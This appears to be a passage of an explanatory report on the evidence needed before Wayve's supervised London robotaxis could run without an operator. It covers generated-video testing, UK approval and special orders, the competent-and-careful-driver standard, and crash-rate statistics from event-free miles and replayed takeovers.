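This would show if a company had tested only on dry afternoons. The university's further claim that the framework will determine whether a system is safe enough for the real world seems too strong, because a car could still fail a complete set of tests. Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor who presented OASISS to a United Nations working party on automated vehicles, also publicly welcomed the London launch, which is relevant because his group and Wayve are research partners.

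### Tests in generated video

Collecting examples of dangerous situations through real driving is slow. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, there is about one crash per 535,000 miles in the US, and 0.064% of crashes are collisions with a tree. At that rate, a test fleet would drive about 840 million miles, on average, for each collision with a tree. Wayve generates such crashes artificially because nobody wants to stage them on public roads.

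Wayve's GAIA programs are world models, neural networks that have learned from driving footage to produce realistic video of what might happen next. With *GAIA-2* (2025), engineers can specify the car's movement, the other road users, the weather and the road layout, and get matching views from several cameras. GAIA-3 followed that December. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and learned from ten times as much data.

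In such a test, engineers might start with a real drive and make an oncoming car swerve. The driving network receives the generated pictures as if they came from its cameras, and chooses what to do. The world model then has to show what the cameras would see after that choice, and the cycle repeats until the danger has passed or the cars collide. Engineers can rerun the scene at dusk, in rain, or as a car with differently placed cameras would see it. They can also test every new version of the driving software on the same set of emergencies, which helps with the problem of retraining.

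GAIA learned from ordinary driving, in which crashes are rare, so it may be least accurate about the events Wayve most needs it for. If a generated cyclist falls in a way that no real cyclist would, the car's response is poor evidence of how it would behave on a real road. The driving model and the simulator could also share gaps, and a test won't reveal something that neither has learned to represent. GAIA-2 can take inputs from Wayve's own driving model, and Waymo, which has announced its own world model (Waymo, 2026), builds its driver and simulator on the same underlying AI.

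Wayve says that early studies found a close match between GAIA-3 results and real driving, and that the share of generated tests it has to reject fell fivefold. The size of that improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate, which could have been 50% or 5%. The match with real driving matters more, and the useful evidence would be a comparison of the same emergencies on a test track and in GAIA. Wayve and Warwick have a government-funded project, DriveSafeSim, to validate world models for safety testing, so they evidently consider the question open.

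Other researchers are cautious. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds no existing benchmark adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. A survey, *World Models* (2026), lists as an open question how far realistic video improves a car's driving decisions. For now, generated tests look better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. Engineers can investigate why a car hit a generated pedestrian, but avoiding ten thousand of them may only show that the car can handle pedestrians as GAIA generates them.

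### Checks around the network

Developers can rely less on the network by adding a simpler, separate system. This system could, for example, monitor the radar and brake for an obstacle regardless of the network's plan. Engineers can inspect and test such a system in the traditional way, but it will sometimes brake for a drain cover or a plastic bag. In Tempe, Uber delayed emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms.

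Wayve hasn't disclosed what independent checks, if any, run in the London cars. Its job advertisements show that it does conventional safety engineering, though it's hard to infer much about the cars from them. Wayve has advertised for a specialist to analyse hazards and component failures for each vehicle and to design a system that keeps the risks acceptable. In September 2026 it was also looking for someone to take charge of the safety case for its robotaxis and define the main claims in that case.

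There is no known public information on whether Ford's own automatic emergency braking stays on in the Mach-E while the AI Driver is driving. Uber had switched off Volvo's equivalent system in the car that killed Herzberg.

### Stopping with nobody at the wheel

If the computer fails on a supervised ride, the operator can steer and brake. Most production cars let a person do this even without power assistance, because the wheel and pedal have a mechanical or hydraulic connection to the parts they control. A driverless car has no operator to take over, so it needs backup braking, steering and power, and enough working computing to bring it to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, ideally a stop out of the way of traffic.

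No known public document shows that the London Mach-E can do this, and the indirect evidence suggests that it can't. Dickmann describes standard production cars that Wayve altered as little as possible, with a human supervisor responsible throughout. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve expects its next platform, Gen 3, to provide a sensor and system architecture suitable for driving without supervision. The London cars could differ from the German one, but if Wayve had fitted them with a second set of brakes and steering, it would have had good reason to say so at the launch.

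Wayve (2026) announced in March that Nissan was developing a robotaxi version of its electric LEAF with "fully redundant systems". The prototype has two main computers, cameras and radar on all sides, and a forward-facing lidar. Uber plans to use it in a Tokyo pilot from late 2026. Wayve is also working with the carmaker Stellantis on driverless robotaxis, according to Futurum Group's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads*. Neither Uber nor Wayve has said which vehicle would carry London's first driverless passengers, but a Nissan or Stellantis vehicle seems more likely than the current Mach-E.

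Switching from the Mach-E to the LEAF would weaken the evidence from the current service. The LEAF brakes differently, has its sensors in different positions and carries an extra kind of sensor, and Wayve would presumably retrain the model for it. Wayve could use GAIA-3 to recreate scenes from the Mach-E's trips as they would appear from the LEAF, but it would still have to show that the LEAF drives as well as the Mach-E on real streets.

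Backup hardware also helps only when the car detects a fault. A dead camera is easy to detect, but a neural network that misclassifies a white lorry as sky may report no fault, and both computers could make the same error if they run the same model.

### Uber's Safety Guidelines

Uber does its own safety check in addition to the official ones. At the launch, Wayve said that any autonomous vehicle on Uber's network "must meet all of the company's Safety Guidelines". In the current edition, Uber (2025) asks each partner for a Safety Plan for each service, describing where and how the cars will run, why the partner considers them safe, how it complies with the law and what it will do after an incident. The partner also agrees to report collisions, traffic citations, complaints and other safety measures every month. Uber's safety team discusses the plan with the partner, visits for a demonstration,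 and recommends whether to allow the cars on the app.

In an appendix on removing the operator, Uber recommends that a partner develop the system with a safety driver, then run a supervised pilot that tests the full system as if it were driverless, and only then launch a limited driverless service. The partner should set entry criteria for each stage, define "safe enough" with numerical targets, such as a collision rate, and provide evidence that the car meets them.

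But the partner chooses the numbers. Uber sets no common standard or threshold, and said in an April summary that it assesses each plan "on its own terms" (Uber, 2026). It judges whether the submission is credible but doesn't verify the evidence behind it, and the partner certifies that the vehicle is safe. "Must meet all" is therefore a weaker requirement than it seems, because Uber's reviewers can find a plan unconvincing but have no common pass mark to apply.

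Uber works this way because its partners' systems differ a great deal and each developer knows its own system best. The guidelines also show that Uber has learned from Tempe. They mention cameras or other systems that detect an inattentive operator, regular breaks, and a list of the manufacturer's safety features that the conversion affects. But Uber presents these as examples of what partners have submitted, so they don't show whether cameras monitor Wayve's operators in London. In a June white paper, Uber (2026) acknowledged its "share of mistakes" in its early days and wrote that today's systems still struggle with complex edge cases.

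Uber has also invested in Wayve and will invest more as Wayve reaches agreed milestones, so it has a financial stake in the company whose readiness it is judging. Uber still has reason to be strict, since another death would harm Uber far more than a delay, but its investment is a good reason to let outsiders see the results. Neither company is known to have published Wayve's Safety Plan for London, Uber's recommendation, the numerical targets Wayve has set for itself or any of the monthly reports. Some of this material would reveal how Wayve's technology works, but the companies could publish a monthly count of collisions without doing so.

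## What the Vehicle Certification Agency must be shown about the car

Uber has no common pass mark for its partners' cars, but the government requires a driverless car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard has no numerical threshold, so the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) has to judge whether the company's evidence is good enough. The Department for Transport described the evidence it expects in its 31 March 2026 guidance for applicants. There is no known later version, and the VCA's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* web page, updated on 22 May, still refers applicants to the guidance for the pilot scheme.

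### Unnecessary, not just seldom needed

A car that needs a safety driver can't enter the pilot scheme, however rarely the driver has to step in. The applicant has to claim that nobody needs to monitor the car "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention".

Moving the operator to an office wouldn't avoid this requirement. The Department for Transport accepts remote assistance only as advice to the car. An employee who had to watch a video feed, ready to brake, would be monitoring the car just as the operator does now, but with a worse view and a delayed connection.

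A company can limit what it claims about its car, because it proposes the deployment area and operational design domain that the application must describe. Wayve's supervised cars go anywhere in London except the airports, but for a driverless pilot the company could ask to operate only in a few boroughs and in dry weather, and exclude the streets its cars handle worst. The car must then detect the limits of that domain. If Wayve excluded rain, the car would still have to respond sensibly when rain began during a trip.

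### Approval, special order and listing

A company first has talks with officials and a pre-assessment, which apparently no operator in London had completed by early September. The formal application covers the company, the vehicles and their modifications, the driving system, maintenance, any remote operations and the legal exemptions the company wants.

Separately, the car needs an approval certificate and a registration, as any car does. Approval covers things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. A manufacturer gets type approval for a whole model, while individual approval covers a single vehicle. Multi-stage approval suits a production car that another company has converted.

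Keeping the steering wheel and pedals is a big advantage because the approval rules assume that a car has a driver. The Department for Transport warns that designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get through the current approval routes. *Approval Standards for AVs*, a report from the transport research company TRL, sets out draft vehicle categories to fill this gap. The Mach-E doesn't have to wait for them, and presumably a robotaxi based on the Nissan LEAF wouldn't either if it kept its controls.

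Even an approved car must comply with regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, which forbids leaving a vehicle on a road without a licensed driver in attendance unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. A driverless taxi would break this rule at least whenever it drove empty to a pick-up. The company therefore needs a vehicle special order, and has to explain which rules the car breaks, why it can't comply with them and what will keep people safe instead.

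For regulation 107, the assessment consists almost entirely of answering that last question. The regulation is an old rule about unattended vehicles, and it is now the legal reason for examining whether software can drive. The department grants the exemption only if the applicant meets its requirements for the vehicle, the safety case, the company's safety management and the operation of the service.

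According to *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, the government's guidance for the emergency services, a special order exempts a vehicle only from the regulations it names, so speed limits and red lights still apply. The order also identifies each vehicle by chassis or registration number, so the company can't add others under the same order. The Transport Secretary can refuse an order even if a company meets every requirement.

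A car that qualifies for the order can be considered for listing. It must be able to drive itself safely and lawfully in at least some circumstances, and the special order removes the legal obstacles. Once the car is listed, its registration record can show that it is self-driving. The government publishes the list, so the public should be able to see when a Wayve car joins it. Listing also affects who pays after a crash, as a later section explains.

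### What the driving system has to do

The first technical requirement is that the system be "free from unreasonable risk" and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. "Unreasonable" implies that some risk will remain. The Department for Transport wants applicants to deal with both malfunctions, such as a failed camera, and "insufficiencies", where every part works as designed but the car still makes a mistake, such as failing to recognise a person in a Halloween costume. The relevant international standards are ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies (the guidance gives the second number as 21488, evidently a typo).

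For Wayve, handling malfunctions mostly requires backup hardware, which the London Mach-E probably lacks. Wayve could fix that by changing the car. Insufficiencies look harder to fix, because nobody can find them by reading a neural network.

The car must also perform the entire driving task safely and lawfully with nobody controlling or monitoring it. Driving lawfully can be difficult for a system that learned by imitation. Wayve's network was presumably trained on many examples of people driving at 23 mph in a 20 mph zone, and it must not copy them.

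The other requirements are more conventional. The company must protect the car against hacking and electromagnetic interference, install software updates securely, and record data about how safely the system drives. It must also show that any simulator it relied on was suitable for the purpose. Wayve must therefore defend GAIA, its generator of artificial driving video, as well as the results GAIA produced.

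These requirements do not rule out a learned driving system or demand that engineers be able to interpret one. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation that opened in June on the safety principles for the permanent scheme, also leaves explainability out of those principles because the government thinks other parts of the rules can handle it better. At least on paper, British regulators would consider end-to-end AI, which Christian Senger of Volkswagen predicted European regulators would never accept. Applicants may propose a different assessment method if the suggested one doesn't suit their system, provided they can show that it is equivalent.

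### How the VCA checks the evidence

The VCA assesses the driving system by auditing the company's processes, reviewing its safety case and running its own tests.

The VCA can't repeat years of Wayve's testing, so it audits whether the company works in a way that produces trustworthy results. Auditors might pick one serious takeover by a safety operator and follow it through the car's log, the engineers' analysis, the retraining and the test that supposedly showed the fault was fixed. If part of that record is missing, the company's other evidence becomes less credible too.

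In the safety case, the company must show how its evidence supports the conclusion that the car is safe. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to structure safety cases, stresses that this takes more than collecting test reports. The company breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, gives the evidence for each, and states the context in which each claim holds. A reviewer can then look for a missing step, or for a test done in one context that the company has used to support a claim about another.

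Finally, the VCA carries out what the Department for Transport calls "spot testing" on roads, on a track and in simulation. These tests are much better at exposing a bad safety case than at confirming a good one. Suppose the company claims that its car fails a certain manoeuvre once in 100 attempts. If the VCA sees two failures in ten tries, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a car that met it would fail that often in fewer than one in 200 such sessions. Ten successes would be only weak support for the claim, because a car that fails one time in 20 would still get through all ten about 60% of the time.

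Cars do not have to pass a fixed exam. This follows the approach of the UN's new rules on automated driving. In the meeting records published with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that they rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail tests. This is sensible because a developer could train a network to do well on any published test. The drawback is that the process depends heavily on whether the VCA's staff can find the flaws in an argument written by people who know the system far better than they do.

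### A safety case for one London hazard

Here is an invented example of such an argument. A bus is standing at a stop on a 20 mph street. A passenger gets off, walks round the front of the bus and steps into the road. She first becomes visible to the car's cameras when she is 6 metres ahead.

A car travelling at 20 mph takes about 6 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road. If a pedestrian appears about 6 metres ahead and the car needs 0.3 seconds to respond, it will hit her at about 13 mph. If the car had already slowed to 15 mph, it would stop in about 5.4 metres, including the response time, and miss her. The most important thing the car can do is therefore to slow down before anyone comes into view.

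The company's main claim might be that, when passing a stopped bus, the car protects a pedestrian who steps out at least as well as a competent and careful driver would. The company would argue that this is true if the car slows down in advance, sees the pedestrian promptly and brakes hard, and if software updates don't make it worse at any of these.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
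|---|---|---|
| The car passes stopped buses at 15 mph or less | Logs of several thousand passes in London, by day and at night | Coaches and rail-replacement buses that don't look like London's red ones |
| It responds within 0.3 seconds of a person coming into view | Track tests with adult and child dummies, and simulated runs in varied light and clothing | Real people move in ways that dummies and generated pedestrians don't |
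| It then stops in about 3.4 metres | Brake tests with a full load of passengers | Greasy roads and worn tyres; in the wet, the car would have to pass more slowly |
| New software does all this as well as the old | The same tests, repeated for each release | Faults in situations that the tests leave out |

All four claims have to hold, because even excellent brakes won't help if the car doesn't treat a coach as a kind of bus. The VCA could run its own tests on the row that looks weakest, perhaps by parking an unfamiliar coach on the track with a dummy behind it.

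Some risk would remain even if the evidence were perfect. A child who runs out 3 metres ahead of a car doing 15 mph will get hit, whoever or whatever is driving. Passing every bus at walking pace would reduce that risk further, but few human drivers do so and it would delay the traffic behind. Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

A human driver with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds would have to slow to about 12 mph to be able to stop within the same 6 metres. A car that passes at 15 mph has still matched the careful driver if the test is whether the pedestrian gets hurt, but a driving examiner might reasonably mark it down for going past too fast.

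### How good is a competent and careful driver?

The phrase comes from the Road Traffic Act 1988, under which people drive carelessly if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Department for Transport considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but reckless. That seems right, and it means a car that only matched Britain's overall crash rate would fall short.

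The Law Commissions also consulted on two alternative standards, which would require automated cars to be safer than the average driver or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. Respondents agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. When ministers later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

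This is hard to measure because crash statistics cover all drivers, and nobody keeps separate figures for careful ones. Some respondents suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the department rejected this for its draft principles. Small British pilots won't produce enough data for years, some police forces' collision records have been unreliable, and officials must decide whether to allow the cars on the road before crash figures are available.

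The department prefers to judge how the car behaves. DVSA, which runs the driving test, has worked with the VCA to adapt its examiners' framework into "behavioural competencies" for automated vehicles, which they will use first for special orders. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

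Another method is to compare the car with a mathematical model of an attentive driver, as in the bus example. Existing models are too crude for places as busy as Oxford Circus. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they follow fixed rules and handle interactions among only one to three road users. It proposes a model trained on a large set of recordings of human driving.

Applicants may get some say in which human benchmark their car is compared with. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, and that either a reference driver or a set of behaviours should be acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that earlier UN and European rules also left the measure open, so the comparison could be based on accident statistics, traffic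 violations or even changes in traffic flow. A company could pick the measure on which its car looks best, so the VCA will need to ask why it chose that one.

The weakest step in the department's reasoning is its view that, if a vehicle shows careful and competent behaviour, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Something like this works for people because the examiner already knows a lot about them. Although a driving test lasts less than an hour, the examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for a man on a crossing will also stop for a woman in a wheelchair. No one can assume that about a neural network, so a behavioural test for software has to cover far more situations than a human test. Even then, it reveals little about mistakes that happen once in a million miles.

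The highways and transport institution CIHT (2026) argued in August that automated vehicles should do more than match careful and competent drivers. The department replies to this kind of objection that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that creating one would put Britain out of line with the UN rules and delay cars that could save lives. RoSPA, the accident-prevention charity, warned that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, since people vary so much with experience, impairment and conditions. Averages could also hide a greater risk to some groups, since a fleet might have fewer crashes in total but hit more cyclists. The draft principles try to prevent this by ruling out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

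In the United States, a carmakers' group and a consumer group both had concerns about the UN version. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) was concerned about the phrase and wanted requirements that officials can assess and verify. Consumer Reports (2026) wanted regulators to judge the system as a driver, against "demonstrable, enforceable standards". These groups don't usually want the same things, which suggests that the standard's vagueness is a bigger problem than its level, since a stricter standard wouldn't make anyone safer if nobody could measure whether a car met it.

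Britain's principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. Until then, the VCA has to use the applicant guidance and the new competencies to judge pilots.

### The UN regulation

The applicant guidance repeatedly cites a UN regulation on automated driving systems, which provides the detail for most of the guidance's technical requirements. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system and to show, through claims, arguments and evidence, that its automated driving system meets the competent-and-careful standard. The VCA can use the regulation as a guide without waiting for it to become law.

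The UN regulation on self-driving cars isn't law yet, although headlines such as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* made it sound final. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the text in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. They have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. A country can agree to it and still choose not to apply it from that date.

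The applicant guidance cites the draft of March 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, records further changes in June. The department has said it may update the guidance accordingly. The working group also plans at least two rounds of amendments, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, the final drafts are due by January 2029. An applicant that starts now may have to revise its safety case before its pilot ends.

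The UN regulation could help Wayve later, because countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. If Japan approved a Nissan robotaxi with Wayve's software, some of the work might not need repeating in Britain. Wayve would still need British authorisation under the full Automated Vehicles Act, for which the VCA will decide whether the car can drive safely and legally on British roads. Under one of the draft principles, any comparison with human drivers should use data representative of British drivers, so good results from Tokyo would be of limited use.

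### Reports, updates and revocation

A company with a special order must notify officials of serious occurrences within 24 hours of learning about them and submit a fuller report within 30 days. For cyber attacks on the car or the company, the first deadline is 72 hours. Reportable events will include collisions and traffic offences. The company must also send periodic reports at intervals that officials set for each pilot.

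These deadlines start when the company learns of an event, so they ensure prompt reporting only if it notices events quickly. On a supervised ride, the operator would feel the car clip a wing mirror. An empty car might drive on, and the company might hear about it days later from the mirror's owner. The requirement to record data helps if a person or software searches the recordings for such events.

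The company must also tell the VCA about certain changes to hardware and software before it makes them. Which changes count will depend on the case and on their likely effect on safety, and the VCA may accept periodic notice of smaller ones. This could be the hardest condition for Wayve to meet, because retraining can alter how the car behaves anywhere, which makes it hard to call any new version of the network a small change. But if every version needs advance notice and a new review, Wayve will either update its cars less often, leaving known faults on the road for longer, or send the VCA more than it can properly read. The Department for Transport doesn't specify how long the VCA has to respond, or whether the company must wait for an answer. It would help if Wayve and the VCA agreed in advance which test results allow an update to go ahead.

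The public might learn more from a driverless pilot than from the present service. The department intends to collect data on safety, traffic and remote assistance, partly so that people can scrutinise its approach. It also wants companies to sign an agreement that may let it share non-personal data with researchers and the public.

If a company breaks the conditions, even by failing to file its reports, the government can revoke the special order. It can also suspend or amend the order over safety concerns, according to Jones Day. Without the order, the cars would again break the rule on unattended vehicles, so the company would have to take them off the road or put drivers back in them.

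## How much driving it takes to show that a car is safe without an operator

The most direct evidence that a car is safe without an operator would be a record of driving in which it hurt nobody. Human drivers hurt few people per mile, so that record would have to be long. A company would need to drive about 670 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars kill no more people per mile than British drivers do. The 15 cars that TfL approved would take roughly 1,100 years to drive that far. Comparing rates of injuries or minor collisions would take far fewer miles, but those miles must be driven without an operator, and Wayve has so far carried passengers in London only with an operator.

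### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has a small chance, p, of injuring someone in any given mile. Its chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − p. Its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

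e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

For example, 300,000 miles without an injury gives 95% confidence that the car injures fewer than one person per 100,000 miles. A car with a higher injury rate would hurt someone in at least 95% of 300,000-mile tests. The true rate may be much lower, but these miles alone aren't enough to show that.

The formula assumes that every mile is an independent sample of the driving that the car will later do. If a company collects most of its miles at night on wide roads, the formula still produces a result, but that result applies mainly to those conditions.

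### The London calculation

In 2025, 1,538 people died on Britain's roads, 29,918 were killed or seriously injured, and there were 127,883 casualties of all severities, according to the final official figures in Highways Magazine. Motor vehicles covered 342.6 billion miles that year, according to the Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain*. Dividing each casualty figure by the miles gives the rates for human drivers in the table below, and dividing 3 by each rate gives the distance a car would have to drive without such an event.

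Neither Uber nor Wayve has said how far the cars drive. The table is based on an assumed 40,000 miles a year for each car, or about 110 miles every day, which is a lot in London traffic. Fifteen cars would then cover 600,000 miles a year.

| Outcome | Human rate per billion miles | Event-free miles needed | 15 cars | 150 cars | 1,500 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 4.5 | 670 million | 1,100 years | 110 years | 11 years |
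| Death or serious injury | 87 | 34 million | 57 years | 6 years | 7 months |
| Any reported injury | 373 | 8 million | 13 years | 16 months | 7 weeks |

So a trial of 15 cars can't show that they are safe on any of these outcomes. Even if the cars hurt nobody in the whole year, the upper 95% confidence limit on their injury rate would be 13 times the British average. Ordinary drivers would have about an 80% chance of hurting nobody over the same 600,000 miles. The trial is much better at exposing unsafe cars. If the cars injured somebody every 100,000 miles on average, they would almost certainly injure at least one person during the year.

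The amount of driving needed also depends on which human rate is used. Transport for London's *London road deaths down again in 2025, but more work to do* (2026) gives provisional figures of 96 deaths and 3,900 serious injuries in London, where the Department for Transport puts traffic at 19.6 billion miles. That is about 204 deaths or serious injuries per billion miles, more than twice the national rate, presumably because London has few motorways and many pedestrians and cyclists. Measured against the London rate, 15 cars would need about 25 years instead of 57. The legal comparison with a competent and careful driver would increase the driving needed. If careful drivers cause half as many injuries as the average, a car needs twice as many miles to show that it matches them.

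Official figures also understate how often people get hurt. The police hear about nearly every death but miss a considerable proportion of injuries, as the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* (2025) acknowledges. A robotaxi company that records every minor injury would therefore look worse than human drivers, whose minor injuries often go unrecorded. In addition, a crash between two cars adds its casualties to the national total once but would put them on both cars' individual records. A fair comparison has to correct for both problems, and each correction raises the human rate and so reduces the miles needed to show that a car is safe.

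Even a good car could easily fail the test in the table. A car exactly as safe as British drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 670 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A single death wouldn't prove the car dangerous, but it would raise the distance needed to about 1.06 billion miles.

### The RAND study and what came after it

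This argument goes back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. The paper calculated that, at the American rate of 10.9 deaths per billion miles, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they matched the existing safety record. Britain's roads are safer, so matching their record would take more miles.

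They considered 275 million miles a minimum because it assumes a car that never kills anyone. If a company's cars killed people at about the human rate, it would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to drive that far. The human rate also changes in the meantime. In the United States, it fell from 17.3 deaths per billion miles in 1994 to 10.9 in 2013.

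Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't "drive their way to safety" before launch. They recommended other kinds of testing, small pilots, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Britain's pilot scheme is close to what they recommended.

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the miles required by including what engineers already know about the car. The formula above assumes no prior knowledge, but a company that has tested the brakes, run simulations and written a safety case has some reason to expect a low crash rate. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the driving record.

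Suppose, for simplicity, that assessors think a car causes deaths at either a tenth of the British rate or twice the British rate. If they start out 90% sure that it has the lower rate, about 88 million miles without a death will make them 95% sure. If they start out 50% sure, they need about 345 million miles.

Real beliefs are vaguer than this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious version of the method, in which assessors state only how sure they are that the failure rate is below some level, and the lowest the rate could be. Many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the calculation uses whichever gives the least confidence in the car. With this method, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reduced RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million in one example. Assuming a realistic number of deaths made the distance prohibitive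 again.

A prior belief that the car is safe justifies less driving only if the belief is itself well founded. If a company is 90% sure of its own car because of simulator results, its case relies on the simulator instead of on road driving. The method does at least require people to state how sure they were beforehand and why.

### Replaying a takeover

All these calculations require data on how the software drives on its own. On a supervised ride, the operator may take over just before the software would have crashed, so the record contains no crash. A million supervised miles without an injury are therefore evidence about the software and the operator together.

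Engineers try to recover the missing crashes by simulating what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. The fullest public account comes from Waymo's own staff. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, described how they did it for cars in Phoenix, Arizona:

1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and simulated where it would have driven over the next few seconds.
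2. They checked whether that path ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. Where it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve, since a real person would have reacted to what the car did.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the speed and angle of the impact and how badly it might have hurt someone.

The third step removes false crashes from the simulation. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, but the operator takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to slow down. If the simulation makes Waymo's car slow but leaves the car behind on its recorded path, the two will collide, although a real driver would probably have braked.

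Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, many of them trivial, over 6.1 million miles of Waymo driving, nearly all with an operator. Counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total and whole types of crash. In four cases, another car tried to pass on the right while Waymo's car was slowing to turn right. The operator took over and prevented a crash each time, but all four cases ended in a crash in the simulation.

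The weak point of these simulations is how they model other people's behaviour. One of the eight most serious events was a simulated head-on collision with a car coming the wrong way. Waymo's car had stopped, and the researchers assumed that the other driver, whom they took to be drunk or very tired, wouldn't swerve. That seems sensible, but the crash happened only because of that assumption. Their models also gave one fixed response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary a lot in how quickly they react. And a replay of a few seconds can't show whether a car whose software had misinterpreted the situation would have got into trouble a minute later.

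Wayve's network drives from camera images, but after a takeover the cameras record the view from the operator's path, which the software might not have followed. To test what the software would have done, the engineers would have to generate the images it would have seen, presumably with GAIA. Wayve could then check its claim that the car would have coped with the parked van in launch week, but the check would be only as reliable as the generated images.

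### From takeovers to a crash rate

Schwall and colleagues found no contact in more than 99.9% of the takeovers they simulated. If that rate applies to the Phoenix data, 29 simulated contacts imply at least 29,000 takeovers (nearly five per 1,000 miles), most of which would have had nothing to do with danger.

A hypothetical company with similar numbers can be used to show how to turn takeovers into a crash rate. Its operators take over five times per 1,000 miles, or 5,000 times per million miles. Its cars still crash twice per million miles with operators on board. Without operators, the crash rate per million miles would be those two crashes plus the ones the operators had prevented.

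| Share of takeovers that averted a crash | Averted crashes per million miles | All crashes per million miles without an operator | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 7 | 143,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 52 | 19,000 |

Every row has the same supervised record of one crash per 500,000 miles. The car's record without its operator ranges from slightly worse than that to 26 times worse, depending only on the share in the first column.

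The share of takeovers that avert a crash is hard to estimate from a small fleet. Fifteen such cars would produce about 3,000 takeovers in a year. If one in 1,000 averted a crash, that would be three. If the engineers reclassified three more as averted crashes, the estimated number of driverless crashes that year would rise from 4.2 to 7.2. The engineers work for the company that wants to remove the operator, so outside reviewers should at least see the borderline cases.

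### Why takeover counts don't compare

Miles per takeover is a simpler way to rank companies, but *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on safer designs for self-driving cars, calls the measure crude because it includes takeovers unrelated to safety. California published such figures for years, and they attracted a lot of attention.

Companies also count different things. Schwall and colleagues included every exit from automated mode, while some of California's rules covered only certain safety-related exits. An operator who takes over to pull into a depot adds to the first count but not the second. The roads matter too, since a car encounters more hazards per mile in Soho than in a Phoenix suburb.

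The operators' instructions may matter most. A company that tells its operators to step in at the slightest doubt will report many takeovers and have few crashes. If the company came under pressure to lower its takeover rate, the easiest way would be to tell operators to wait longer, which would make the cars more dangerous. Within one company, on the same routes and with the same instructions, a falling takeover rate is a reasonable sign of progress, though it could also mean that the operators have become less attentive.

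### New software and old miles

*Certified Control* takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. If Wayve released a new model every month, the 15 cars would drive each version about 50,000 miles. Driving that distance without an injury would show only that the car has fewer than one injury per 17,000 miles, which even a bad driver could achieve.

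A new version of the software usually drives much like the old one, so a company can partly count the old version's miles if the new version does at least as well on the same tests. But the company has to keep some tests out of the development of the new version. Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software that was in the car at the time, because newer versions had already been improved using lessons from those takeovers, which would have made the test too easy.

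### What other evidence can add

Near misses are attractive as a measure because they are much more common than crashes. If a car had one every 1,000 miles, 15 cars would take about two months to record the 96 needed to estimate the rate within 20%. Researchers define a near miss by how close the car came to a collision. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), for instance, uses a margin of half a second or less.

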